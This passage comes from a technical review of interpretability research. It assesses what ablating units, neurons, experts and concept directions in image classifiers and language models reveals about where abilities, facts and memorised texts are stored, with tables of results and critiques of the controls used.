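They then zeroed one unit at a time and recorded how much the error rose on test images from all classes. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, selectivity barely predicted the damage (a correlation of 0.095). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Each removal took out one of that network's 2,816 filters, or 0.04%. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated. Removing non-selective units generally did as much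 harm as removing selective ones, or more. Morcos and colleagues warned that trying to understand networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test and also measured accuracy on each class separately. They used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. One unit in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

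Each class had the same number of test images, so overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the 365 classes. Even if accuracy on one class fell from 100% to zero, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.27 percentage points. This explains much of the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but they found that it did more damage to the worst-hit class.

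The explanation works less well for CIFAR-10. It has only ten classes, so a 23-point accuracy loss in one class would lower the average by a noticeable 2.3 points. Selectivity also predicts class-specific damage only weakly. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation with an absolute value of only about 0.22 between a unit's selectivity and the largest accuracy loss in any class when that unit is removed. Some highly selective units were critical to a class, but many were unimportant.

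Judging a unit by its worst-hit class can mislead, because the largest of 365 changes can look impressive even if all of them are noise. As a control, Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of units by rotating the layer's activations, zeroing one coordinate and rotating back. The worst class loss was smaller for these mixtures than for single units, both in AlexNet and in a second network. Class information is therefore aligned with individual units to some extent.

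Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed groups of units from another classifier of the same 365 places. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt performance on a given class, then tested the removals on images they had not used for the ranking. For ski resorts, the top four units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

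| Units removed, out of 512 | Telling ski resorts from other places (chance 50%) | Naming all 365 places (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Results were similar for other classes. Removing a class's top 20 units, 4% of the layer, reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. Within this layer, the 20 units are therefore nearly necessary and sufficient for recognizing the class.

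The units are less clearly specific to ski resorts. Averaging over all classes can hide damage to similar scenes, just as it hid the loss of youth hostels. All-class accuracy fell by 0.7 points, or about 255 points when summed over 365 classes. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of those, so other classes must have lost well over 100 points in total. We would expect this if a snow detector also helps the network recognise other snowy scenes. Bau and colleagues found that the units that best matched a recognisable concept tended to be important to many classes. The network relies on a small set of units to recognise ski resorts, but it also uses at least some of them to recognise other places.

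Bau and colleagues compared removing the top 20 units with removing the least important ones, not a random 20. Zhou and colleagues did include a random control, in AlexNet. Removing the ten units most important to a class, about 4% of a standard AlexNet's last convolutional layer, lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units had a negligible effect.

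Redundant copies may also have affected the single-unit results. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that Amjad and colleagues confirmed Morcos and colleagues' result for single units, but that selectivity appeared beneficial when they removed many units together. Training may affect the number of copies. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, greatly reduced the class-specific damage from removing any single unit in Zhou and colleagues' network. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can become robust to dropout by copying information into several units.

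Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity during training instead of ablating units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that reducing selectivity made networks more robust to naturally corrupted images. Networks may therefore not need selective units to perform well, even if a network that has them comes to depend on them.

### Recovery after random pruning

In *Recovering from Random Pruning*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) made much larger cuts, removing 25%, 50% or 75% of the filters in each layer of a classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They chose the filters either at random or by one of six rankings of importance. They retrained the network briefly after pruning each layer and for longer at the end.

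The intact network had an accuracy of 69%. After losing half its filters and being retrained on a tenth of the data, it scored 56.9% when the filters were removed at random and between 54.3% and 59.3% when they were chosen by a ranking. After retraining on all the data, it scored 67.0% with random pruning and 67.6% with the best ranking. Random pruning also did little lasting harm to a network that locates objects in images. When Mittal and colleagues removed half of that network's filters, its score fell from 0.66 to 0.648.

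In one test, they kept the filters that mattered most for 52 of the 1,000 classes and retrained the network on those classes alone. With half the filters removed, accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 82.0% when they kept a random half. With 75% removed, it was 65.5%, compared with 69.2% when they kept random filters.

The 52 classes may still have had special filters, since retraining can change what any surviving filter does. Recovery after a large cut is therefore very weak evidence about where a concept was stored. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports an even more extreme case, in which a network lost about 80% of the filters in its most important layers and recovered to within 4 points of its original performance.

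### Removing coding ability

Language models have no fixed list of classes, so researchers usually compare performance on two collections of text. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove the ability to predict computer code while preserving the ability to predict general text. They scored each feed-forward neuron $n$ by

$$\text{score}(n)=\frac{\text{average }|h_n|\text{ on code}}{\text{average }|h_n|\text{ on general text}+\epsilon},$$

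where $h_n$ is the neuron's activation and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They pruned the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores in the damaged model, and repeated this until no neurons were left.

Dividing the two averages gives a different ranking from subtracting them, as Lo and colleagues did. Suppose one neuron averages 10 on code and 9 on other text, and another averages 0.5 and 0.05. Subtraction ranks the first neuron higher (1 against 0.45), although it is almost as active on other text as on code. Division ranks the second higher (10 against 1.1). Ranking by ratio therefore makes strongly active general-purpose neurons less likely to be removed.

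In OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, pruning could lower accuracy by about 35% on code and 5% on general text, or by about 80% on code and 20% on general text. The damage grew fairly smoothly as pruning removed more neurons, with no sign that a small group held the whole ability. Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text. Narrower targets could be easier to separate. When Pochinkov and Schoots removed the class "rocket" from an image classifier, accuracy on rockets fell from 93.9% to 0 and accuracy on the other classes fell from 89.8% to 89.4%.

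The baseline was random pruning, which is needed because general damage can affect one ability sooner than another. In the reverse task of forgetting general text but keeping code, pruning by some rankings of attention neurons separated the two abilities less well than random pruning did.

Even choosing neurons by the ratio can still remove essential ones. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, removing 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons reduced the share of toxic comments from 1.5% to zero. The score on a general knowledge test fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second removal of the same size, the knowledge score dropped to zero and the model produced garbled text. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the second removal included a few critical feed-forward neurons.

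They were also surprised to find that models trained with dropout separated code from general text better than Pythia, which was trained without it. This seems to contradict the image experiments, where dropout made single units less important to particular classes. Copying might explain both results. If dropout spreads an ability over several similar specialised neurons, removing one has little effect, but a ranking that identifies the whole group lets researchers remove them together. But the models also differed in other ways, so dropout may not be the cause.

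### Language units and reasoning units

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) adapted a test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They showed ten language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the units whose activity was most reliably higher for the sentences. As in the location-name experiment, a unit was one position in the vector that each layer passes on. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 units in total.

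Zeroing the top 0.125% of units, about 164 in that model, lowered scores on tests of grammar and language understanding by 0.8 standard deviations, averaged over the ten models. Zeroing the same number of random units from the rest of the model lowered them by 0.1. With the top 1% zeroed, the Llama model continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of". With a random 1% zeroed, it still continued it with "jumps over the lazy dog". Localisation predicts this contrast, but the reverse happened in DistilGPT2, where random pruning did more damage.

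The model clearly needs these units, but for more than language narrowly defined. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without them cannot do any task presented in words, which includes every task a language model receives. Comparing sentences with nonsense identifies whatever units the model uses to process normal text. Random units are a weak control for this. A better control would be units that are equally active on all normal text but not selective for sentences.

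The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues located units for difficult arithmetic and for theory of mind (working out what other people believe) and removed the top 1%. The expected pattern appeared in only three of ten models for arithmetic and four of ten for theory of mind.

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) then tested 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Zeroing the top 1% of units did not do significantly more damage than zeroing random units, and on one mathematics test, zeroing the least active 1% did the most damage. On theory-of-mind tests, zeroing the arithmetic units did more damage than zeroing the theory-of-mind units. A difference in activity, which Lo and colleagues also used, seems an unreliable guide to which units these abilities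 depend on.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, had more success with a ranking that also considers a neuron's effect on the answer. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as $86+15$ and $86+16$. They then estimated the importance of feed-forward neuron $i$ as

$$(h_i'-h_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i},$$

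where $h_i$ and $h_i'$ are its activations on the two prompts and $m$ is the model's preference for one answer over the other. A neuron whose activation changes greatly but has no influence on the answer scores zero.

They did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they took the top 0.1% of neurons, replaced their activations with those from the alternative prompt, and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks of the same broad type (language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning) and by 2.5% on tasks of other types. Zeroing the neurons gave similar results. This is a more demanding test of specificity than a comparison with random neurons, because the control neurons are important for another ability.

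Removing the language neurons that Han and colleagues identified cut accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on reasoning tasks by less than 0.5%, whereas removing AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units had disabled everything. The difference probably comes from the comparison used to find the neurons. Han and colleagues compared pairs such as "the key is" and "the keys are", so anything the model uses for both cancels out. The remaining neurons handle something narrower than language as a whole and are easier to remove without affecting other abilities.

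Specialisation was weaker for social reasoning, with losses of 7.9% on tasks of that type and 2.0% on other tasks. Tasks of the same type also shared fewer neurons than "modular" might suggest. The average overlap between the top neurons of two tasks was 12.9% within a type and 3.0% across types.

### Switching off experts

In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which experts (feed-forward blocks) process each word. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, has 5,760 experts in 45 layers. For each word, it uses eight of the 128 experts in a layer, plus one that is always on. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, looked for the experts that a model uses to recall individual facts. They asked the same question in 12 to 42 languages and selected experts that the router used more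 when the model answered correctly than when it failed. To avoid general-purpose experts, they excluded the first and last layers and any expert used heavily across many questions.

They then switched off the selected experts, about 20 per question or 0.35% of the total, which forced the router to use others, and asked the question again. In one control they switched off the same number of random experts, and in the other they switched off the experts they had located for a different question. In the second model in the table, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they switched off about 17 of the 6,144 experts per question.

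| Experts switched off | GLM: right answers lost | GLM: wrong answers corrected | Qwen: right answers lost | Qwen: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Located for this question | 48.0% | 3.9% | 35.5% | 3.4% |
| Located for another question | 7.3% | 3.8% | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| Random | 5.0% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 3.2% |

The question-shuffled control also showed that experts that mattered for one fact were only slightly more important to unrelated facts than random experts were, so they do not simply support question-answering in general.

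For 69 of 381 questions, GLM-4.5-Air could no longer give the right answer in any language. It had originally answered each question correctly in about ten languages on average. If each of ten answers had an independent 48% chance of being lost, all ten would be lost for fewer than one in a thousand questions. Losses therefore seem to cluster, and some facts seem to depend heavily on the selected experts in every language. But some of the 69 would be questions that the model had originally answered in only one or two languages.

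Neither control accounts for how much the model was using the experts. Switching off an expert that the router would not have chosen changes nothing, and the router chooses only 6% of a layer's experts for each word. But the located experts were in use when the model answered correctly. A stricter control would switch off experts that were as active as the located ones on the same question, but no more active when the answer was right.

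The method also works only for facts that a model knows in some languages but not others. It was much less effective when the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages, so well-known facts may be stored more redundantly.

Each expert has roughly 17 million weights, so 20 of them have about five times as many as the whole of DistilBERT. Bandarkar and colleagues found that these experts were spread across the layers, and caution that they may help to retrieve a fact rather than store it. Making the router favour them did not help the model answer, so they were often necessary but apparently not sufficient.

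### Self-repair

An ablation can also seem harmless because later layers compensate for it. McGrath and colleagues described this self-repair in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). It happens without retraining or any change to the weights, because later layers receive a different vector and respond differently. For example, a later unit might promote the right answer only when earlier layers have not already done so.

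Suppose a unit adds $d$ to the model's score for the right answer. Later layers add $L$ when the unit is on and $L'$ when it is off. The loss that ablation measures is

$$(d+L)-L'=d-(L'-L).$$

If the unit normally adds 3 to the score and the later layers raise their contribution from 2 to 4 when it is removed, the score falls by only 1. Ablation then understates the unit's normal role by two-thirds. With full compensation, the score doesn't fall at all, and ablation can't distinguish the unit from one that never contributed. Later layers could have compensated in this way for some of the selective units that Morcos and colleagues removed without effect.

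Self-repair also differs from having two copies that are always active, because the backup may do little until the first unit is removed. A search for active units in the intact network could therefore miss the backup. Ablation tests whether the network can perform without a unit. This is useful for someone who wants to remove a concept, but it doesn't identify which units normally produce it.

Mixture-of-experts models can also compensate for ablation because the router replaces every missing expert with another. Bandarkar and colleagues see signs of this in the 3 to 4% of wrong answers that became right after ablation, compared with about 2% that change between runs anyway. If a model can reach new right answers through replacement experts, it can presumably also keep existing ones that way, so the 48% loss may understate how much GLM normally relied on the located experts.

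Pochinkov and Schoots recalculated their scores after every 2% cut, partly to catch backup units. A neuron that becomes active on code only after others are removed can rank high in the next round. When they instead ranked all the neurons once, in the intact model, small cuts worked about as well, but among the largest cuts, removing more neurons sometimes made the model better at code.

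## Removing the neurons or vectors behind a memorised text or a single concept

Broad abilities such as coding, grammar and arithmetic unsurprisingly depend on many neurons. A single sentence that a model can recite is much narrower, so it might depend on fewer. In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that each fact corresponds to a small set of "knowledge neurons" in the feed-forward layers. Such a claim is hard to check because nobody knows where any particular fact is stored.

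Chang and colleagues designed two tests to get around this. In the injection test, they wrote new sentences into randomly chosen value vectors, then checked how many of those vectors various methods could find. In the deletion test, they took texts that a model had memorised during ordinary training, switched off the neurons that each method selected, and measured how much of each text the model lost.

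### Five ways to score neurons

All five methods score each feed-forward neuron for one text, then select the top-scoring neurons, a fixed percentage of each layer. The simplest, Activations, multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its value vector, which gives how much the neuron adds to the layer's output. Zero-Out switches off one neuron at a time and records how much worse the model predicts the text. This takes a lot of computation because GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, has 307,200 feed-forward neurons.

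Dai and colleagues' method, integrated gradients, does not remove any neurons. In the version that Chang and colleagues tested, it scales a layer's activations up from zero to their normal values and adds up each neuron's influence on the way:

$$\text{score}_i=h_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial P}{\partial h_i}(\alpha h)\,d\alpha .$$

Here $P$ measures how well the model predicts the text, and the activations are set to a fraction $\alpha$ of their normal values. The scores of all the neurons in a layer add up to the difference in $P$ between having the whole layer on and having it off.

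Chang and colleagues adapted the other two methods from work on shrinking networks. Slimming multiplies each neuron's activation by an adjustable number $m_i$, keeps the model's own weights fixed, and looks for the values that minimise

$$\ell(m)+\lambda\sum_i |m_i| ,$$

where $\ell(m)$ is the model's error on the text and the second term is a penalty for leaving neurons on. The neurons that stay on despite the penalty are the ones that help most in reciting the text. Hard Concrete works similarly but pushes each $m_i$ towards exactly 0 or 1, which matches a test in which neurons are either fully on or fully off.

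Slimming and Hard Concrete search for a small set of neurons that is enough to recite the memorised text, whereas the deletion test measures whether the model can recite it without that set. A set can be enough to recite the text without being necessary. If the model holds two copies of a text, the search may select only one, and deleting the selected neurons would then leave the other copy in place.

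### Finding a sentence whose location is known

The injected sentences were 156 definitions of things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. None of the models had trained on texts that recent. For each sentence, Chang and colleagues took a fresh copy of the model, picked 0.1% or 1% of its value vectors at random, and trained only those until the model could recite the sentence almost perfectly. The table shows the percentage of the changed vectors that each method found in the 0.1% case.

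| Method | GPT2-XL, top 0.1% selected | GPT2-XL, top 0.5% selected | Pythia-6.9B, top 0.1% selected | Pythia-6.9B, top 0.5% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 47.5% | 68.0% | 46.4% | 82.3% |
| Slimming | 35.4% | 69.5% | 48.5% | 71.0% |
| Zero-Out | 14.3% | 31.9% | not run | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8% | 29.7% | 29.3% | 39.6% |
| Activations | 7.5% | 30.6% | 34.0% | 59.5% |
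| Random neurons | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Every method did far better than chance. Even Activations, the weakest on GPT2-XL, found 75 times as many of the changed vectors as a random selection of the same size. But when the best methods selected exactly as many neurons as there were to find, they missed about half.

Some of those misses may not be real errors. The training could change any vector in the chosen set, but it didn't have to use them all. If a neuron is almost inactive on a sentence, almost none of its value vector reaches the output, so that vector can do little to store the sentence, but leaving it out still counts as a miss. This would also help explain why recall was lower when Chang and colleagues spread a sentence over 1% of the vectors. In Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete found 36.8% of those vectors in its top 1%. Chang and colleagues suggest that information is easier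 to locate when it is more concentrated.

The injection test shows that these methods can find a memory that training has forced into a small set of vectors, but not whether a model would store a sentence that compactly if training could change all its weights.

### Deleting a text the model memorised by itself

For the deletion test, Chang and colleagues collected 505 memorised passages for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT2-XL. The GPT2-XL passages included poems, famous quotations, software licences, code and contact details. Given the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a passage, the Pythia models could reproduce the next 48 almost perfectly.

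The researchers then switched off 0.1% or 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest, where removing neurons hurt recall of all the passages alike. They measured the percentage of tokens the model still predicted correctly, both in the target passage and in the others. Accuracy started at nearly 100%, and the table shows how many percentage points it fell when they switched off 0.5% of the neurons.

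| Method | GPT2-XL, target text | GPT2-XL, other texts | Pythia-6.9B, target text | Pythia-6.9B, other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 | 4.8 | not run | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

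Removing the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete ranked highest made Pythia-6.9B forget 57.7% of the target text, while removing the same number of random neurons did almost nothing. At this size of cut, the random control shows that the ranking works and that removing 0.5% of the neurons does little harm in itself.

It is less clear how much of the remaining 42% was still memory. The model saw the correct earlier tokens at every step, so it could have guessed some of the next ones from grammar and context alone. To tell how much was memory, we would need the score of a model that had never seen the passage.

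In Pythia-6.9B, half a percent of the neurons is roughly 2,500, spread over 31 layers, for a continuation of 48 tokens. Removing them also lowered the scores of about 500 other passages by an average of 14.7 points each, so removing just over half of one passage also removed the equivalent of more than 70 others. Ordinary text was affected less. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, rose by only 0.52.

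The methods are best compared using cuts that do about the same damage to the target. Integrated gradients looks the most specific in the table, and Chang and colleagues describe it as the best at preserving other texts, but it also damaged the target less. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 0.1% of neurons with Hard Concrete lowered the score on the target by 29.2 points and on the other texts by 3.8, while removing 0.5% with integrated gradients lowered them by 32.3 and 4.9. The trade-off is about the same, and Hard Concrete needed a fifth of the neurons. The results are similar on GPT2-XL, but integrated gradients was more specific on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

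The other texts damaged tended to be related to the one targeted. In GPT2-XL, removing the neurons for one mailing address also impaired recall of other addresses, and removing those for one literary passage could impair recall of poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues found web pages that quote several such works together, which might be how the model learned to link them. They leave open whether Hard Concrete selected the wrong neurons or the model uses the same neurons for related texts.

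Removing about 300 neurons from a single layer of GPT2-XL, or 0.1% of the neurons outside the lowest layer, generally erased much less of the target text than removing the same number from across all the layers, so the memory was spread across layers. Layer 1 was the exception, but removing neurons there also badly damaged other texts.

Chang and colleagues also found that the neurons Zero-Out ranked highest were not the most damaging to remove as a group, even though Zero-Out directly measures the effect of removing each neuron. Scores for single neurons miss redundant copies and losses that self-repair hides. The researchers think Slimming and Hard Concrete did better because these methods consider many neurons at once.

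### Superposition and other ways to spread a concept

The collateral damage might mean that the methods are imprecise, or that neurons are the wrong thing to remove. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

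The usual explanation, also given in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is superposition. On this account, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activation across many neurons. The directions can't all be perpendicular, but they can be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in a layer of 3,072 neurons typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.02. Concepts therefore barely interfere with one another as long as few are active at once.

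Superposition would make removing neurons a blunt tool. Suppose that a concept has the direction $u$, a vector of length 1, and that later layers read off its strength as $u\cdot h$. If the concept is active with strength $a$, so that $h=au$, then switching off a set $S$ of neurons leaves a strength of

$$a\Bigl(1-\sum_{i\in S}u_i^2\Bigr).$$

Switching off a single neuron removes a concept completely if the concept is stored only on that neuron. If the concept is spread evenly over 200 neurons, switching off 20 of them removes only 10% of it, and also removes part of every other concept whose direction uses the same 20.

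Collateral damage doesn't prove superposition, though. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons. For example, a layer with two neurons might represent two concepts, "cat" with the pattern $(1,1)$ and "car" with the pattern $(1,-1)$. This layer has no superposition, because it has as many neurons as concepts and the patterns are perpendicular. But both neurons respond to both concepts, so removing either neuron damages both.

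A small effect from removing one neuron is also ambiguous, because either redundant copies or a distributed pattern can produce it. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) distinguishes the two by removing a block of units from one layer and adding back a simplified version of the block's output, limited to a chosen number of independent directions. If the block contains many copies of a few things, a few directions are enough, however many units it has. Four directions achieved 95% restoration in the first layer, which suggests redundancy, while layers 9 and 10 needed about 256, which suggests a distributed pattern. The transformer tested has unusual building blocks, so ordinary models may not divide up the same way.

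### Concept vectors and edited directions

One response to this problem is to look at a neuron's output rather than at what activates it. A language model's last step multiplies its final vector by a matrix $U$ with one row for each token, which gives every token a score. Multiplying a neuron's value vector $v_i$ by the same matrix shows which tokens that neuron promotes. If the highest scores in $Uv_i$ went to "violin", "cello" and "orchestra", one might guess that the neuron relates to classical music.

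Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, used this projection to find hundreds of what they call concept vectors in two open language models. Ablating a concept's vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial attempts to recover it. Existing unlearning methods, which train a model to stop showing some piece of knowledge, hardly changed the vectors and mostly suppressed them while the model was running. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined individual neurons and similarly found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

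Zeroing a value vector has the same effect as switching off its neuron, so Hong and colleagues' result is evidence that some concepts depend heavily on particular neurons. It doesn't show how common such concepts are, because the benchmark includes only concepts for which someone could find a readable vector. The projection would also miss a neuron whose output only becomes meaningful after later layers have processed it.

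Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, cut more finely than whole neurons. Their method, PISCES, uses a second model to break feed-forward vectors down into simpler, interpretable directions called features. In simplified form, a value vector becomes

$$v_i\approx\sum_k c_{ik}f_k ,$$

where $f_k$ is a feature and $c_{ik}$ is how much of it the vector contains. PISCES identifies the features that belong to the target concept and removes them from the weights. If a neuron promoted both words about cricket the sport and words about insects, switching it off would lose both, whereas subtracting the sport feature would leave the insects.

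In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, PISCES reduced accuracy on the target concept to as little as 7.7%. This was only slightly lower than with leading erasure methods, but PISCES improved specificity by up to 31% and robustness by up to 41%. If the better specificity comes from editing features instead of whole vectors, at least some concepts are easier to separate as directions than as sets of neurons. That would fit the separable "cat" component that Kwon and colleagues found spread over an image classifier's weights.

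Neither study shows whether the erased concept was gone from the model. A model can resist adversarial prompts and still relearn the concept quickly, and a gain in robustness over other methods is only relative to other damaged models. It would help to test how quickly the model relearns the concept compared with a control model that was never trained on it.

### The same fact in different question formats

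Elhelo and colleagues found different sets of components behind the same fact in different question formats. This casts doubt on the usual assumption of researchers who try to remove a concept, which is that there is one thing to remove. Their ablation evidence is easier to assess alongside a separate experiment on how models acquire facts during training.

Researchers tested 105 saved versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, from early in training to the finished model, on 230 facts in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false judgements. If the model kept each fact in a single store, once it could produce a fact in one format, it should also produce it in any other format it had generally learned to handle. This prediction failed in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test it, and in 50.3% of cases for a 32-billion-parameter model.

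A single store could explain some of these failures if it holds some facts more strongly than others. A faint memory might be enough to pick the right capital from a list of four but not to name it unprompted. The results partly fit this. When a model first showed a fact by choosing an answer, it could then produce that fact in other formats (leaving aside true-or-false statements) in 3% to 42% of cases, compared with 40% to 90% when it first showed the fact by producing the answer. Strength alone doesn't easily explain the failures among facts first shown by producing the answer, because a model that can name a capital unprompted should be able to recognise it in a list.

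In the ablation experiment, Elhelo and colleagues kept the sets of components for a given fact completely separate by barring any component that an earlier set had used. The sets still barely overlapped when the researchers dropped this rule.

A more serious limitation is that the search penalised any set whose removal harmed the same fact in other formats, so it probably left out components that every format needs, however important they were. The experiment therefore shows that each format depends on some components of its own, but the formats may also share others. The degree of separation also varied. Elhelo and colleagues computed an entanglement score from how much of the target survived removal and how much else suffered, with 0 meaning that removal eliminated the target and harmed nothing else. The score averaged 0.11 for formats in which the model produces an answer and 0.21 for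 those in which it chooses one.

The sufficiency test has a similar weakness. Elhelo and colleagues copied activations from a run on the intact question. If the selected components came late in the network, their activations could already contain an answer that earlier layers had retrieved. Some of the components may therefore carry a fact to the output in a particular format, while the fact is stored elsewhere.

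On questions about which country a landmark is in, removing a format's own components from Gemma-2-9B lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it first reasoned step by step in writing. The researchers then removed the components of the other format whose removal did the most harm. This lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11% to 31% for answers with reasoning. Reasoning seems to let the model recall a fact using other formats' components, and to make it depend on them.

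Testing an ablation in only one format is therefore risky. Removing the components used for open questions about France could appear to delete the fact that its capital is Paris, even though the model could still pick Paris from a list or reach it by reasoning. Elhelo and colleagues didn't check whether a single format has several interchangeable sets of components, so even more places may be able to supply one fact.

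### Are single neurons cleaner than researchers thought?

The case for looking beyond neurons rests largely on the belief that most of them are polysemantic. Several studies from 2026 challenge this belief. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with the features learned by sparse autoencoders, the most popular tool for splitting activations into features. It found that explaining what a model does takes no more neurons than learned features.

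In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, had helped to find the circuit that was the first evidence for superposition, in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. On re-examination, no later neuron read the car signal back out of the dog neurons, so the network wasn't using them to store cars. Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with modern improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

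Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two single-purpose poles. The figures are preliminary, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single function.

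The idea of "one main job" is also fairly broad. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These stages are connected, but somebody who saw only the first and last might call the neuron polysemantic. How broad a job is also depends on the size of the network. A small image network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one might have separate neurons for many kinds of car.

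A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how much the weaker activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. A different set of neurons stayed on for each token, so this isn't the same as pruning 92.2% of them. Most neurons had either a single role or one that was overwhelmingly more important than the rest, though Tigges and colleagues say that some are truly polysemantic.

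They also checked whether short written descriptions captured what the neurons do. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron would fire from random text with 95% accuracy. When they switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description, they reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. This is better evidence than a plausible label because it ties the description to the neuron's effect on the model.

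*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to limit the rise in prediction error to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed per token was about 286,000, compared with about 14,000 for the smallest. The number also grew with model size in the three other families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models.

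Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, whose 2023 paper had argued against neurons as the unit of study.

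Yet Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually kept giving the right answer about a single fact until they had changed many neurons. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but still readable.

### One job per neuron, many neurons per concept

The number of concepts a neuron serves does not determine how many neurons a concept needs. Suppose every neuron in a layer of 1,000 serves exactly one concept. The layer could hold 50 concepts with 20 neurons each, or five concepts with 200 neurons each. If a concept's neurons contribute equally and their effects add up, removing 20 of them destroys the whole concept in the first case but only a tenth of it in the second.

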